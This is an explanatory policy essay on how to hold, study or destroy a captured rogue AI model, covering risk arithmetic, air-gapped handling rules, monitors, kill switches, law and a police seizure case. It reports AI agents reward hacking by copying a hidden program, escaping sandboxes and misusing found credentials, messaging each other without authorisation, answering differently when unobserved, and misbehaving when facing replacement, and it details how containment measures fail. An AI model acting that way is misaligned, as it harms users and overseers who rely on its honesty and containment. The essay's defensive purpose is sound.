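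In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) retells the year's AI incidents as a string of virus leaks and imagines the public demanding outside oversight. She complains that AI companies regulate themselves, while virologists must obey institutional, national and sometimes international rules. Her criticism is fair, but regulation alone isn't enough. Inspectors had visited the Birmingham laboratory and allowed its work to continue.

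None of these commentators rejects the comparison, but it has limits. The biggest is that a virus copies itself in any susceptible person or animal it reaches, while a model needs suitable computers. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID* argues that a pathogen needs a host, a border and time, while an agent needs only an open connection. This is true of an attack on someone else's servers, but if a large model tried to move its weights, investigators would have more time to respond than Birmingham's health officials had.

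Time in storage also changes the danger from viruses and models differently. A stored virus can become more dangerous as people with immunity die and children without it are born. That is why the 1977 flu hit the young, and why a mistake in 2005 caused alarm. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, laboratories in 18 countries received kits for checking their accuracy that contained H2N2, a flu virus to which nobody born since 1968 had immunity. WHO told them to destroy the samples. A stored model will probably become less dangerous for a while, as companies repair the flaws it can already exploit and defenders get better models, but a capable model could still find new flaws.

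Copies of a model are harder to track than vials of virus. A laboratory has to grow more virus to make another vial, and a stolen vial will be missing from its stock. Anyone with access to a model's weights file can copy it perfectly and leave the original in place. Restricting a model to two approved sites would reduce the number of people who could lose it, but inspectors would find it much harder than with a virus to confirm that no other copies existed.

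The rinderpest method doesn't transfer well either. Turning a genetic sequence back into a living virus takes skill, equipment and materials, whereas a complete record of a model's weights is already a working copy of the model. The nearest equivalent to a sequence is the record of how the developer trained the model, but repeating that training would be expensive and might produce a model that behaves differently.

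Investigators who wanted to record a captured model and then destroy it could therefore keep only descriptions and measurements, such as transcripts, test results and samples of its internal activity. They would have to decide in advance what to measure, because after deleting the model they could not test a new theory about why it attacked someone. A virologist with a rinderpest sequence, by contrast, can still investigate questions that nobody had thought of in 2019.

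## When is running a captured model worth the risk?

People who hold a captured model can destroy every copy, store one securely, or run one under set conditions. The best choice depends heavily on how likely the model is to return some other way. If other copies are probably still loose, studying the captured one adds less to the danger. If the clean-up has nearly succeeded, studying the captured copy may be the main way the model could return, so investigators need a much better reason to run it.

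### The dispute over IM1

On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate incidents like the Hugging Face attack. It had already documented 44 cases, at four AI companies, of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. They would also interview staff, read complete transcripts and use AI classifiers to search the training data for earlier signs of the problem. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests adding ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the resulting behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

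The same day, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had locked IM1 away from its own researchers. METR and Redwood Research then carried out their inquiry without the model. Redwood still praised OpenAI for supplying the transcripts and raw reasoning, calling this "an excellent precedent". Critics discussing the report online complained that nobody outside OpenAI could run experiments on what had caused the behaviour. One saw no good reason to shut out OpenAI's own researchers permanently, and others guessed that the company was protecting its research secrets.

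Some critics also worried about what later AI systems would learn from the lock-up. Future models will probably train on accounts of the incident. If they learn that a model caught misbehaving disappears for good, they may try harder not to get caught. Anthropic acted on a related concern in November 2025, when it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

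Nobody has shown that later models behave differently after learning that a captured model was locked up. Learning that a misbehaving model soon went back to work might have a worse effect on them. The possible effect on later models is a fair reason for developers to explain what they do with locked models, but a weak reason to run one.

### Destroying every copy

A stored model has to be kept secure for as long as the file exists, through changes of staff, ownership and storage systems, whereas deletion has to work only once. Deletion also ends requests for access to the model. Similar requests have helped to keep the last smallpox stocks in existence.

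Investigators can also learn a lot after the model is gone. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* draws on a review of millions of transcripts from training and evaluation. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not see. It found a way to access the original, copied it and was rewarded. The review also found that unauthorised messages between agents stayed about equally common throughout one of the training runs behind IM1, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI could have learned all this without keeping a copy of IM1.

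Deletion is hard to confirm, however, as the stray IM1 checkpoint showed. If a developer deleted every copy it knew about and an altered one turned up later, the developer would have no original to compare it with. The developer could also still train a similar model, perhaps without understanding what went wrong. And a company with something to hide could use safety as an excuse to destroy evidence.

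### Keeping one copy locked

Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want the United States to investigate serious AI incidents much as it investigates plane crashes. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel people to provide evidence. No agency has both the authority and the expertise to do the same for AI. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, everyone who has examined the OpenAI incident had the company's consent.

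The comparison supports keeping at least one copy of a captured model. If the developer deleted the model before investigators with legal powers arrived, the most important piece of evidence would be gone. A court might also need a copy, for example if someone accused of releasing the model disputed the prosecution's account of what it could do.

Keeping the model locked away also gives people time to build better sandboxes and better methods for examining models. A question that would take a hundred risky runs to answer today might later take one run, without giving the model any tools, but by then investigators may no longer need the answer.

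Some readers of METR's report raised concerns about the agents' welfare, pointing to the emotional language in the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had not studied that language systematically, and nobody knows whether a model like IM1 has experiences. If it does, deleting it might harm it irreversibly, but running it through impossible tasks hundreds of times might harm it too. This uncertainty is a reason to keep the model locked away rather than delete it, and to avoid needless reruns.

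Holders who lock a captured model away permanently accept the risk of theft and learn nothing in return. Keeping the model makes more sense if they say who could use it, for what purpose, and when they will reconsider destroying it.

### Running it under conditions

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, a model that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents. It found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they did more reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but the records can't easily separate the causes. Agents with hard tasks also worked longer, which gave them more time to find the board. Investigators could give IM1 the same task in several simulated worlds and change one possible cause at a time. If it attacked just as often without messages from other agents, OpenAI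 would need a different explanation.

Reruns can also show whether a model was misaligned or merely confused. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action doesn't show which, and that researchers who looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. At Anthropic, closer study pointed away from a benign explanation, and the company changed its first diagnosis after rerunning the models.

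Some of the evidence for that change could only have come from running them. Anthropic interrupted Mythos 5 at various points in the transcript of its attack and asked whether it was causing real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers. When the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, this rose to 27 percent. The effect is modest, but it suggests that the model's answers depended on more than the evidence it had.

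The reruns also showed that similar attacks may need different remedies. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. Mythos 5 was much less responsive to evidence that the internet was real. Better instructions about permission might therefore greatly reduce Opus 4.7's attacks, while Mythos 5 seems to need a change in training.

Developers can also use a model known to misbehave as a benchmark. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes Siren, a test in which Anthropic put six models in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses. Each model was given a routine maintenance task, with something useful, such as a login credential, outside the sandbox. Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8 percent of scenarios, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 percent for the four newest models. Without the Mythos 5 result, the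 low rates might only have meant that the traps were unattractive.

The comparison also helped Anthropic test a remedy. When it added six rules and a description of the sandbox to the instructions, the newest models left the sandbox in about 2 percent of cases or fewer, but Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter. A developer that tested the rules only on its newer models could have wrongly concluded that they would keep a model like Mythos 5 in the sandbox. However, the newest models also suspected more often that they were being tested, which weakens the comparison.

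Even with full access to a model, investigators may not find the cause of its behavior. Anthropic had its models and training records but couldn't identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found examples of such reasoning during training, but they didn't become more common as training went on. Even without knowing exactly what had gone wrong, Anthropic reduced the problem in a separate test by adding more alignment exercises to the training.

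METR's next investigation should show how much outsiders can learn with better access. In September, Anthropic said it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents over eight weeks, with an extension if both sides agree. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are much more generous than the six days and fixed dates METR had at OpenAI. Anthropic's summary of the terms does not specify whether METR may run the models.

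No findings from the inquiry appear to be public yet. METR published a report on Anthropic on November 5, but it is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the investigation into the incidents.

### A worked example

These numbers are made up, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose each study of a captured model, from unlocking the weights to locking them up again, has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a re-release. One study may include thousands of runs. If the studies are independent, the chance that at least one of 40 causes a re-release is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 percent.

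With only four studies, the chance of at least one re-release falls to about 2 percent. Making each of the 40 studies ten times safer would reduce the total by nearly the same amount. But a laboratory can simply decide to run fewer studies, whereas a tenfold improvement in safety requires engineering that is very hard to verify. By the rule of three, a laboratory would need about 600 studies without a re-release to support a claim that the risk per study is at most 0.5 percent, and about 6,000 to support 0.05 percent, which is more than anyone will run on one captured model.

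The model might also return in other ways, such as from a copy that the clean-up missed. Let q be the chance that it returns in one of these other ways, p the chance of a re-release per study and n the number of studies. If these risks are independent, the total chance that the model returns is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of return without any study | Total with 4 studies | Total with 40 studies | Percentage points added by 40 studies |
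|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 19.8% | About 18 |
| 30% | 31.4% | 42.7% | About 13 |
| 90% | 90.2% | 91.8% | About 2 |

In the 2 percent case, a programme of 40 studies would make a return about ten times as likely. In the 30 percent case, it would add a similar number of percentage points, but the risk would already be large.

Studies can also reduce the chance of a return if they help people find surviving copies. In the 30 percent case, four studies would lower the total risk if they cut the risk from other sources to below about 28.6 percent, which seems achievable. Forty studies would have to cut it to below about 14.5 percent, or roughly half. In the 2 percent case, four studies would have to remove almost all of the risk from other sources to lower the total, and 40 would raise the total even if they removed all of it. Investigators who want to run a model after a successful clean-up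 therefore need to justify it by a different benefit, such as preventing the next rogue AI.

Storing the model is also risky. A stored copy with a 2 percent chance of loss per year is about as risky over five years as 20 studies. A badly guarded archive could be more dangerous than a few careful studies, and destroying the model after those studies could be safer than keeping it unused for decades.

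The 18 percent figure depends on the studies being independent, but they might share a sandbox or a contractor. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a shared sandbox has a hidden flaw, and that if it does, each study has a 10 percent chance of causing a re-release. The average risk is still 0.5 percent per study, but the chance of at least one re-release in 40 studies falls to about 5 percent. Most of this risk would disappear if someone found the flaw before the studies began. If each of 40 institutions built its own sandbox, someone would have to check all 40.

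The calculation counts only re-releases. It leaves out attacks that a model makes on outsiders while its weights stay in the laboratory, as IM1's did. Such attacks could be much more likely than a re-release.

### Which benefits need a run

| What investigators want | Do they need to run the model? | When the answer is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| To find surviving copies | Rarely | Within days |
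| To recognise the system's methods | Sometimes | For weeks or months |
| To identify a suspicious file | They need the weights, but usually not a run | As long as copies might exist |
| To correct the training that caused the problem | Often, to test an explanation | Before similar training resumes |
| To compare newer models with it | Yes | As long as the tests remain relevant |

Nobody has measured how quickly these benefits fade, so the last column is a judgement based on the incidents of 2026.

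Searching for copies is the most urgent task. At OpenAI, a second group of agents was using the stolen signing key within six days. Responders need to search storage, network records and rented servers immediately. Running the captured model in a simulation might suggest where else to look by showing which hosting services it tries first, but any copies could have moved by the time investigators had built a safe simulation.

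The system's methods also show up mainly in logs. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer over transcripts from the Hugging Face attack and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Running the system can produce variations that the logs don't contain, which would help a security firm build detectors that don't depend on one exact sequence of commands. Some of these findings lose value as companies replace stolen credentials and fix the flaws. Findings about habits, such as leaving messages for other agents, probably stay useful longer.

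Logs are less useful when investigators need AI to read them. METR's Hjalmar Wijk called the AI analysis of the OpenAI transcripts "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A few well-chosen reruns of the model would let investigators check an AI reader's explanation.

The best reason to run a captured model is to correct the training that produced it. This work is less urgent than the search for copies, so investigators have time to prepare. The results could prevent failures in many later models, but they will be much less useful once the developer has trained several new models in the same way. Developers could also do ablation tests without running the captured model. But those tests involve training new models, some of which may behave like the old one, and each would need its own custody.

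### When the weights are already public

If anyone can download the weights, the situation is close to the 90 percent row in the table, where 40 studies add only about two percentage points. Other people will run the model whatever the investigators decide, and many of them will be less careful. Defenders also have more to gain from learning what the model does, because they may meet it again.

Investigators still need a closed sandbox when the model's weights are public, because it can attack outsiders as easily as a secret model can. They should also keep the system's harness, notes and the results of any further training in custody, because releasing them could let someone rebuild the dangerous system from the public model.

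### Where the camps disagree

People could agree about much of this and still disagree about whether to destroy, lock up or run a captured model, because they make different guesses about a few facts.

One source of disagreement is how many studies there will be. Supporters of running IM1 may have in mind a few experiments at OpenAI. An opponent may expect that once OpenAI allows those, a government institute will ask for its own copy, then a security firm and several universities. Both could accept the 0.5 percent figure and disagree only about whether there will be 4 studies or 40. A binding limit on the number of studies would narrow that disagreement.

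They also disagree about whether the clean-up worked. Someone who thinks a hidden copy is likely has good reason to study the model and prepare for its return, while someone who trusts the clean-up will see the study as the main danger. Evidence could settle part of this disagreement, but OpenAI hasn't published any search for copies of IM1 outside its own systems.

People also disagree about how much the records leave unexplained. If OpenAI's account of the attack is right and complete, running IM1 would mostly confirm it. Anthropic had the transcripts and its first explanation was still wrong, which is a good reason to doubt that records are enough. But its later reruns didn't find a root cause either, so people who want to run IM1 shouldn't promise one.

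The last is how much damage a re-release would do. Dozens of studies might be worth the risk if people could shut the model down again within a day. If it could survive indefinitely and cause serious harm, even a 2 percent chance of re-release could be too high. The disagreement here is partly about values, because people differ on how much risk a laboratory may impose on everyone else to learn something useful.

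For IM1, the case for running a few simulated reruns inside OpenAI looks stronger than the case for locking the model permanently. The reruns could test predictions from OpenAI's explanation, and the company still trains models to persist and to work together. There is much less reason to send copies to other institutions. No copy is known to exist outside OpenAI, so each new holder would add a way for the model to escape.

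## What handling rules would make the study acceptably safe?

A programme of study on a captured model is acceptably safe if the chance of a re-release over the whole programme, including storage, stays below a stated limit, set before the first run by someone other than the investigators. A limit on each run wouldn't cap the total risk, because investigators could keep adding runs. Investigators shouldn't set the limit themselves, because they get most of the benefit while everyone else shares the risk.

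Regulators already set limits like this for other dangers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive says an industrial site should normally expose a member of the public to no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year.

Storage and studies both count toward the limit on re-release risk. Suppose a regulator allows a 1 percent chance of re-release over two years. If storage adds 0.1 percent a year, about 0.8 percent is left, which is enough for eight studies at 0.1 percent each. A ninth would need a safer method or a new decision. A captured model can also attack outsiders while its weights stay in place, so the programme needs a separate limit for such attacks.

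These figures are invented, and nobody can yet measure the real ones. Risk analysts usually break a threat into steps and estimate the probability of each. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) explain that this doesn't work for loss of control because there is no agreed list of steps, no past catastrophe to learn from, and no mature test of how inclined a model is to misbehave.

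A limit is still useful because it makes the holders write down their assumptions. Suppose a release requires three barriers to fail in the same study, and their failure rates are 1 in 20, 1 in 10 and 1 in 20. If the failures are independent, the chance of a release is 1 in 4,000. But if a contractor's mistake opens all three barriers in 1 study out of 100, the chance is slightly over 1 percent, about 40 times higher. Raftari warns that layers of defence add little when several depend on the same service or credential. Holders should therefore look for shared weaknesses before they add another barrier.

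The rules below are in the order they apply during a case. Rules marked "Inference" follow from the accidents of 2026 or from laboratory history, but no published guidance on AI models appears to contain them.

| Rule | Standing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count and seal every copy | Established practice for evidence | Days of searching before work can start |
| Split the keys | Established practice for valuable encryption keys, published proposal for weights | Delay, and the loss of the model if too many key holders drop out |
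| Write down the question and use the least exposed method that answers it | Inference | Some questions go unanswered |
| Use few sites | Established practice for smallpox, published proposal for models | Less independent checking |
| Keep an air gap and share no services | Established practice for secret networks, inference for shared services | Staff must bring in all software beforehand |
| Use no live credentials | Published proposal | Fakes may give away the test |
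| Limit computing power and running time | Published proposal | Rare or slow behaviour goes unseen |
| Keep two people present | Established practice at secret sites, published proposal for weights | Twice the staff |
| Use a separate monitor and a physical cut-off | Published proposal | False alarms interrupt runs |
| Keep outputs out of training data | Inference | Less material for training detectors |
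| Wipe the machines | Established practice in malware analysis | Expensive hardware stays out of ordinary use |
| Set a date for renewed approval or destruction | Inference | A good question may come too late |
| Report near misses | Established practice in aviation, published proposal for AI | Embarrassment and legal exposure |

### Before anyone opens the file

Holders should first count the copies of the system, because every later rule protects only the copies they know about. Nevo and colleagues point out that thoroughly securing one copy doesn't help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. Thiergart said in a 2025 talk (*Security*) that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops.

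The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) contains the most practical published guidance on this. Developers who sign it agree to keep a register of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's weights. They also agree to encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and to decrypt them only for legitimate use and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. For a captured model, the register should also list backups and the checkpoints of closely related models. The holders should keep searching even after they think the register is complete, as OpenAI's stray checkpoint shows.

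Splitting the key to the encrypted file among several holders prevents one dishonest or careless person from opening it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of control for important operations on weights. In Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method from 1979, the key becomes a point on a random curve and each holder receives a different point as their share. The curve can be chosen so that any three shares are enough to redraw it, while two reveal nothing about the key. If each of five holders independently has a 5 percent chance of losing control of their share, thieves have about a 0.12 percent chance of getting at least three. The method gives no protection once the holders have combined their shares and the weights are in a computer's memory.

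The investigators should then write down what they want to know, which results would change their minds, and why a less exposed method wouldn't answer the question. Someone outside the team should approve the request. This prevents a team that asked for a few conversations from connecting tools out of curiosity. Raftari proposes a signed record that names the model version, the tools, the permitted connections, the running time, the stop conditions and the people responsible. The record wouldn't help much with a question as vague as "what can it do?", because almost any experiment would help answer that.

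Approval can also become a formality. Raftari suggests mixing prohibited requests in with real ones to see whether reviewers reject them. A committee that approves the prohibited requests shouldn't be trusted to review real ones.

### Where to keep it

Keeping a captured model at fewer sites means fewer staff and backups to secure, which is also why only two laboratories officially hold smallpox. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose in *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* that outsiders audit AI models on locked-down computers in secure reading rooms. Investigators could travel to a captured model and study it in the same way.

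The developer's own site is the obvious place to run the study, but the developer would then control what outside investigators can do, as OpenAI did during METR's inquiry. A government site would make the investigators more independent but would create another copy of the system. If outsiders work at the developer's site, the body that sets the risk limit should also settle disputes about access.

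Holders can use RAND's security levels to decide how secure a site needs to be. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Some measures for weights | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | All copies on a few monitored systems | Not specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Dedicated devices, and approval by several people for sensitive access | 2 |
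| SL4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations | Isolated storage, and hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, and supervised access for everyone | 8 |

SL4 seems to be the minimum security for holding a secret model with hacking skills like IM1's, since foreign intelligence services would want the model. SL5 would be better, but Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that it was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the standard by Thiergart and colleagues, hopes to make it possible for AI companies by 2028 or 2029. IFP has proposed a US national effort to reach SL5.

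Much of the difficulty with SL5 comes from serving customers over the internet while keeping the weights isolated. A captured model, unlike a commercial one, has no customers, so its holders can disconnect it completely. They would still struggle with other parts of SL5, such as finding chips that protect the weights even from someone with physical access to the machine.

Experts disagreed about some of RAND's measures. Some told Nevo and colleagues that weights can't be secure unless access is limited to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. The disagreement was largely about productivity, which matters much less for a model that only a few investigators need to use.

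The levels were also designed mainly to guard against human thieves. Thiergart and colleagues say much of their standard would also help against a misaligned model, but their first draft contains no measures specific to one. A site could therefore reach a high level and still be badly prepared for what the captured model might do.

### Setting up the room

An air gap works only if the room shares nothing with the outside, including package caches, login systems and log storage. Thiergart and colleagues allow encrypted links between sites in their air-gapped network. For a captured model, one room with no links would be easier to check.

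Staff also have to test the air gap. Raftari argues that they should measure connectivity before and during every run, because stating that there is no internet access isn't a control. The testers at Irregular wrongly believed for months that their environments were closed.

The study still needs software and data from outside. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all incoming data in a separate staging area and screening it for material designed to manipulate AI systems, though they acknowledge that nobody can yet detect it reliably. For a captured model, this material could include a message from another rogue agent hidden in a harmless-looking file.

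Results have to come out too, and the holders can limit how much data leaves. A million tokens of transcript takes up about 4 megabytes, so a quota of 1 gigabyte would hold about 250 million tokens, but only about 7 percent of the smallest version of a 27-billion-weight model. Recordings of a model's internal activity are much larger. If one layer of the model produces 8,000 numbers for each token, at two bytes each, a million tokens produce 16 gigabytes. Investigators would have to analyse these recordings inside the room and bring out only the results.

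Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding next to the weights and require staff to test and sign each program before running it. These rules would slow the work and frustrate interpretability researchers, who often write code as they go, but they would also make it hard for a researcher to slip in a program that copies the weights.

Inside the room, a design like Airlock could restrict what the agent's machine can reach. Somebody could still carry a drive out of the building despite an air gap, and harmful code could still leave in a file small enough to fit within a quota.

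The room should contain no password or key that works anywhere else. Raftari recommends fakes, some of which raise an alarm when an agent uses them. Keeping real credentials out limits the damage if the air gap fails, since agents in several of the 2026 incidents used real credentials they had found. It doesn't protect against passwords the model can guess, and a model that recognises the fakes may behave differently.

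Time limits work because long searches have caused much of the trouble. A two-hour limit would have interrupted all four of Anthropic's incidents, which each took at least 10 hours. Investigators should also limit how many copies run at once and erase the agents' files between runs. Otherwise the next agent could continue from the last one's notes, as IM1's agents did through the package cache. These limits can't stop an agent that succeeds quickly. Investigators who want to study what agents do on the second day of a run will have to ask for an exception.

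### During a run

Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorised people in the secure area at all times. This is meant to prevent anyone from secretly copying the model or doing it small favours. The model would have to persuade both people, or one would have to do these things in front of the other. The rule fails if the two collude or if the second person stops paying attention, which is likely after weeks of uneventful runs. Changing the pairs regularly would help with both problems.

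The monitor should run on equipment the captured model can't reach, and it should check the model's actions as well as its text. Raftari proposes comparing the shortest time in which an agent could do harm with the time needed to raise an alarm and stop the agent. Human monitoring alone is often too slow. Even over a very slow connection, an agent can send a command in seconds, while OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The monitor therefore has to block dangerous actions before they happen, and people can deal with whatever it misses.

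They also need a switch that cuts the power without relying on software. Cutting power to a seized server can destroy evidence, but here the sealed copy is already safe, so the people in the room have little reason to hesitate.

Someone must have clear authority to use the switch. Carlucci and colleagues studied what AI companies publish about controlling their internal systems. They found a named authority that could expand a model's use, but none that could restrict it. The companies may have such people without saying so publicly. For a captured model, either person in the room should be able to stop a run without asking permission, and only someone outside the team should be able to restart it. OpenAI's conditions for re-enabling its models include review, and Raftari would also require evidence that someone has dealt with the cause of the failure.

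### After the run

Because a model's outputs can pass on its traits to models trained on them, investigators should keep transcripts and recordings out of training data. They can also add a canary string, a distinctive run of characters that marks a document for exclusion, but this works only if developers check for it. Anyone who wants to train a detector on the transcripts should ask permission and treat the detector as possibly contaminated.

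Malware laboratories such as GQ reset their machines after each sample, and staff studying a captured model should take at least as much care. Wiping the machines removes leftover tools and messages that another agent could use. But wiping may miss code hidden in a device's built-in software, so the machines should stay in the room between studies, and staff should destroy the drives at the end.

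Every approval should have an end date. If nobody renews it, the holders should destroy the model unless a court needs it. People who want to keep the model then have to make the case for it, whereas putting off a decision on smallpox leaves the stocks in place. The holders can destroy the model quickly by destroying enough shares of the split key that fewer than three remain. This makes all encrypted backups unreadable, including forgotten ones, but a copy that someone made while the weights were unlocked would survive.

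Near misses are valuable because they happen much more often than disasters. In the earlier example, a release would happen about once in 4,000 studies, but a barrier that fails 1 time in 20 would probably fail at least once within a few dozen studies. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976, and British law requires pilots and airlines to report many kinds of dangerous event. The EU's code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise".

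For AI, Raftari wants near misses studied in the same way as successful breaches, and Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting of risks and incidents. Staff will report more if their employer can't punish them for honest mistakes, but they still can't report failures they didn't notice.

### What the law required in December 2026

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to require a licence to hold a captured model. By contrast, an American laboratory must register with the government before it can keep a listed pathogen such as Ebola virus, and it must report any theft, loss or release.

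The most relevant American law is California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large AI developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and manage catastrophic risks. According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), these explicitly include risks from using models internally. But each developer writes its own framework, and the law's definition of a reportable incident covers theft of weights only if it causes death or injury. The law also doesn't cover a police force or university that holds a model.

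No federal law appears to cover custody. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that in July 2026 lawmakers were proposing to require a way to shut models down in an emergency. The federal government can still act forcefully. siliconsandstudio's *The Model You Downloaded* reports that a June export-control order took two commercial models offline worldwide for 18 days. But that order concerned who could use the models, not how to store a dangerous one.

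The EU goes further. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to deal with dangers that include AI acting outside human control, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Developers can meet these duties by following the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The code's security commitment lasts until the developer makes the weights public or securely deletes them, so it still covers a model that has been locked away. The commitment exempts models less capable than one the public can already download. Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

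It is disputed whether the Act covers models in testing. Apollo Research quotes a provision that excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) quotes the definition of a general-purpose model, which also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. Constantin (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026) reports that lawyers think this puts testing outside the Act.

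A Commission official disagreed, at least in part. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the official says that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Pistillo argues that it applies earlier, when a company starts using a model itself, because the Act covers systems that a provider supplies "for own use". The exception, in Pistillo's reading, is a system that the company built and used solely for scientific research. Apollo Research acknowledges that this is less certain for general-purpose models than for the systems built on them.

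The official thinks the Act already applies to IM1. It is less clear whether it would cover a model that a company locked up before the model had affected anyone outside. The argument may soon reach the courts. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, decided that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient. It sent formal requests for information, including about whether models run in environments they can't break out of. According to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, formal cases could open in December or January, and the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

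Britain relies on voluntary guidance. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out basic security measures and is meant to contribute to an international standard. No British statute appears to deal specifically with custody of dangerous model weights. General laws on hacking, evidence and data protection apply in all three places, but they don't cover how to run a captured model safely.

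### A police case, from seizure to disposal

Suppose a hosting company tells a British police unit that a rented server is attacking other computers. The server turns out to be running a rogue agent, and its disk contains a 54-gigabyte weights file for a model with 27 billion weights. The police want to know whether other copies exist.

They should first ask the company to suspend the server. A rented server is often a virtual machine, which the company can freeze from outside while saving its memory. That stops the agent at once and preserves a usable copy of the weights even if the file on disk is encrypted. If the server is a physical machine, the company should disconnect it from the network before anyone copies its memory.

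The police also need the company's traffic, login and payment records before it deletes them. Copies may be running in other countries too. The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, lets police ask member countries to preserve data quickly. It may be harder to know whom to tell about the agent itself. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

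An officer then makes a verified copy of the disk and memory, encrypts it, splits the key and starts the register. The register also lists the company's frozen server and its automatic backups. Nobody should upload the file to a public malware-scanning service, which might pass it to other companies. The police can share its hash instead.

The study's written question is "Where else is this model?", and investigators can answer much of it from traffic records. Suppose the records show that the server received 54 gigabytes on its first day and later sent out 24 gigabytes, with 22 going to one address overnight and 2 to about 200 others.

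The machine that sent the original 54 gigabytes had a copy of the model and may still have it. The address that received 22 gigabytes could also have one, because the model takes up only 13.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight. The other 200 addresses received 2 gigabytes in total. Even at one bit per weight the model takes up 3.4 gigabytes, so they couldn't have received a complete copy from this server, even if the agent divided it among them. But 2 gigabytes is plenty for the agent's harness and notes, which could have started another agent on a model that was already at one of those addresses.

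This reasoning depends on complete records, but many hosting companies keep only samples of their traffic. The agent could also have told another machine to download the model from the original source, which this server's traffic wouldn't show. The police therefore need to repeat this analysis at the source and at the address that received 22 gigabytes.

An examiner can read the start-up scripts, the agent's notes and its account details without running anything. Payment records may reveal other rented servers. The examiner should alert the owners of any stolen passwords so they can change them. AI developers can compare the model file's hash, or measurements of its weights, with those of their own models.

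Running the model would do little to help the police find its copies, so they don't need to build an air-gapped room for that purpose. A model's weights don't normally change while it works, so they hold no record of which servers it used. If an officer asked the model where its copies were, it could only guess, unless the officer also gave it the agent's notes, which the officer could read directly.

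Running the model might become useful if the trail ended at a host with no records. Investigators could then give the model its old notes in a simulated world and see which hosting companies it tried next. The police should ask an approved site, such as one run by the UK's AI Security Institute, to do this under the rules above. The results would suggest where to look but wouldn't prove that a copy was there.

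When the search ends, the police should report only what their evidence supports. For example, they might say that they found and seized two further copies, and that their records cover only the last nine days, so they can't account for earlier downloads from the source. They shouldn't say that no copies remain.

If someone goes on trial for releasing the agent, the defence may want to test the model. Giving its experts their own copy would break the rule about keeping the model at few sites. US federal law on child abuse images offers a useful precedent. The images must stay in the care of the government or the court, but the defence must have ample opportunity to examine them there. Nobody appears to have extended this to model weights, and a judge might decide that the defence needs more access.

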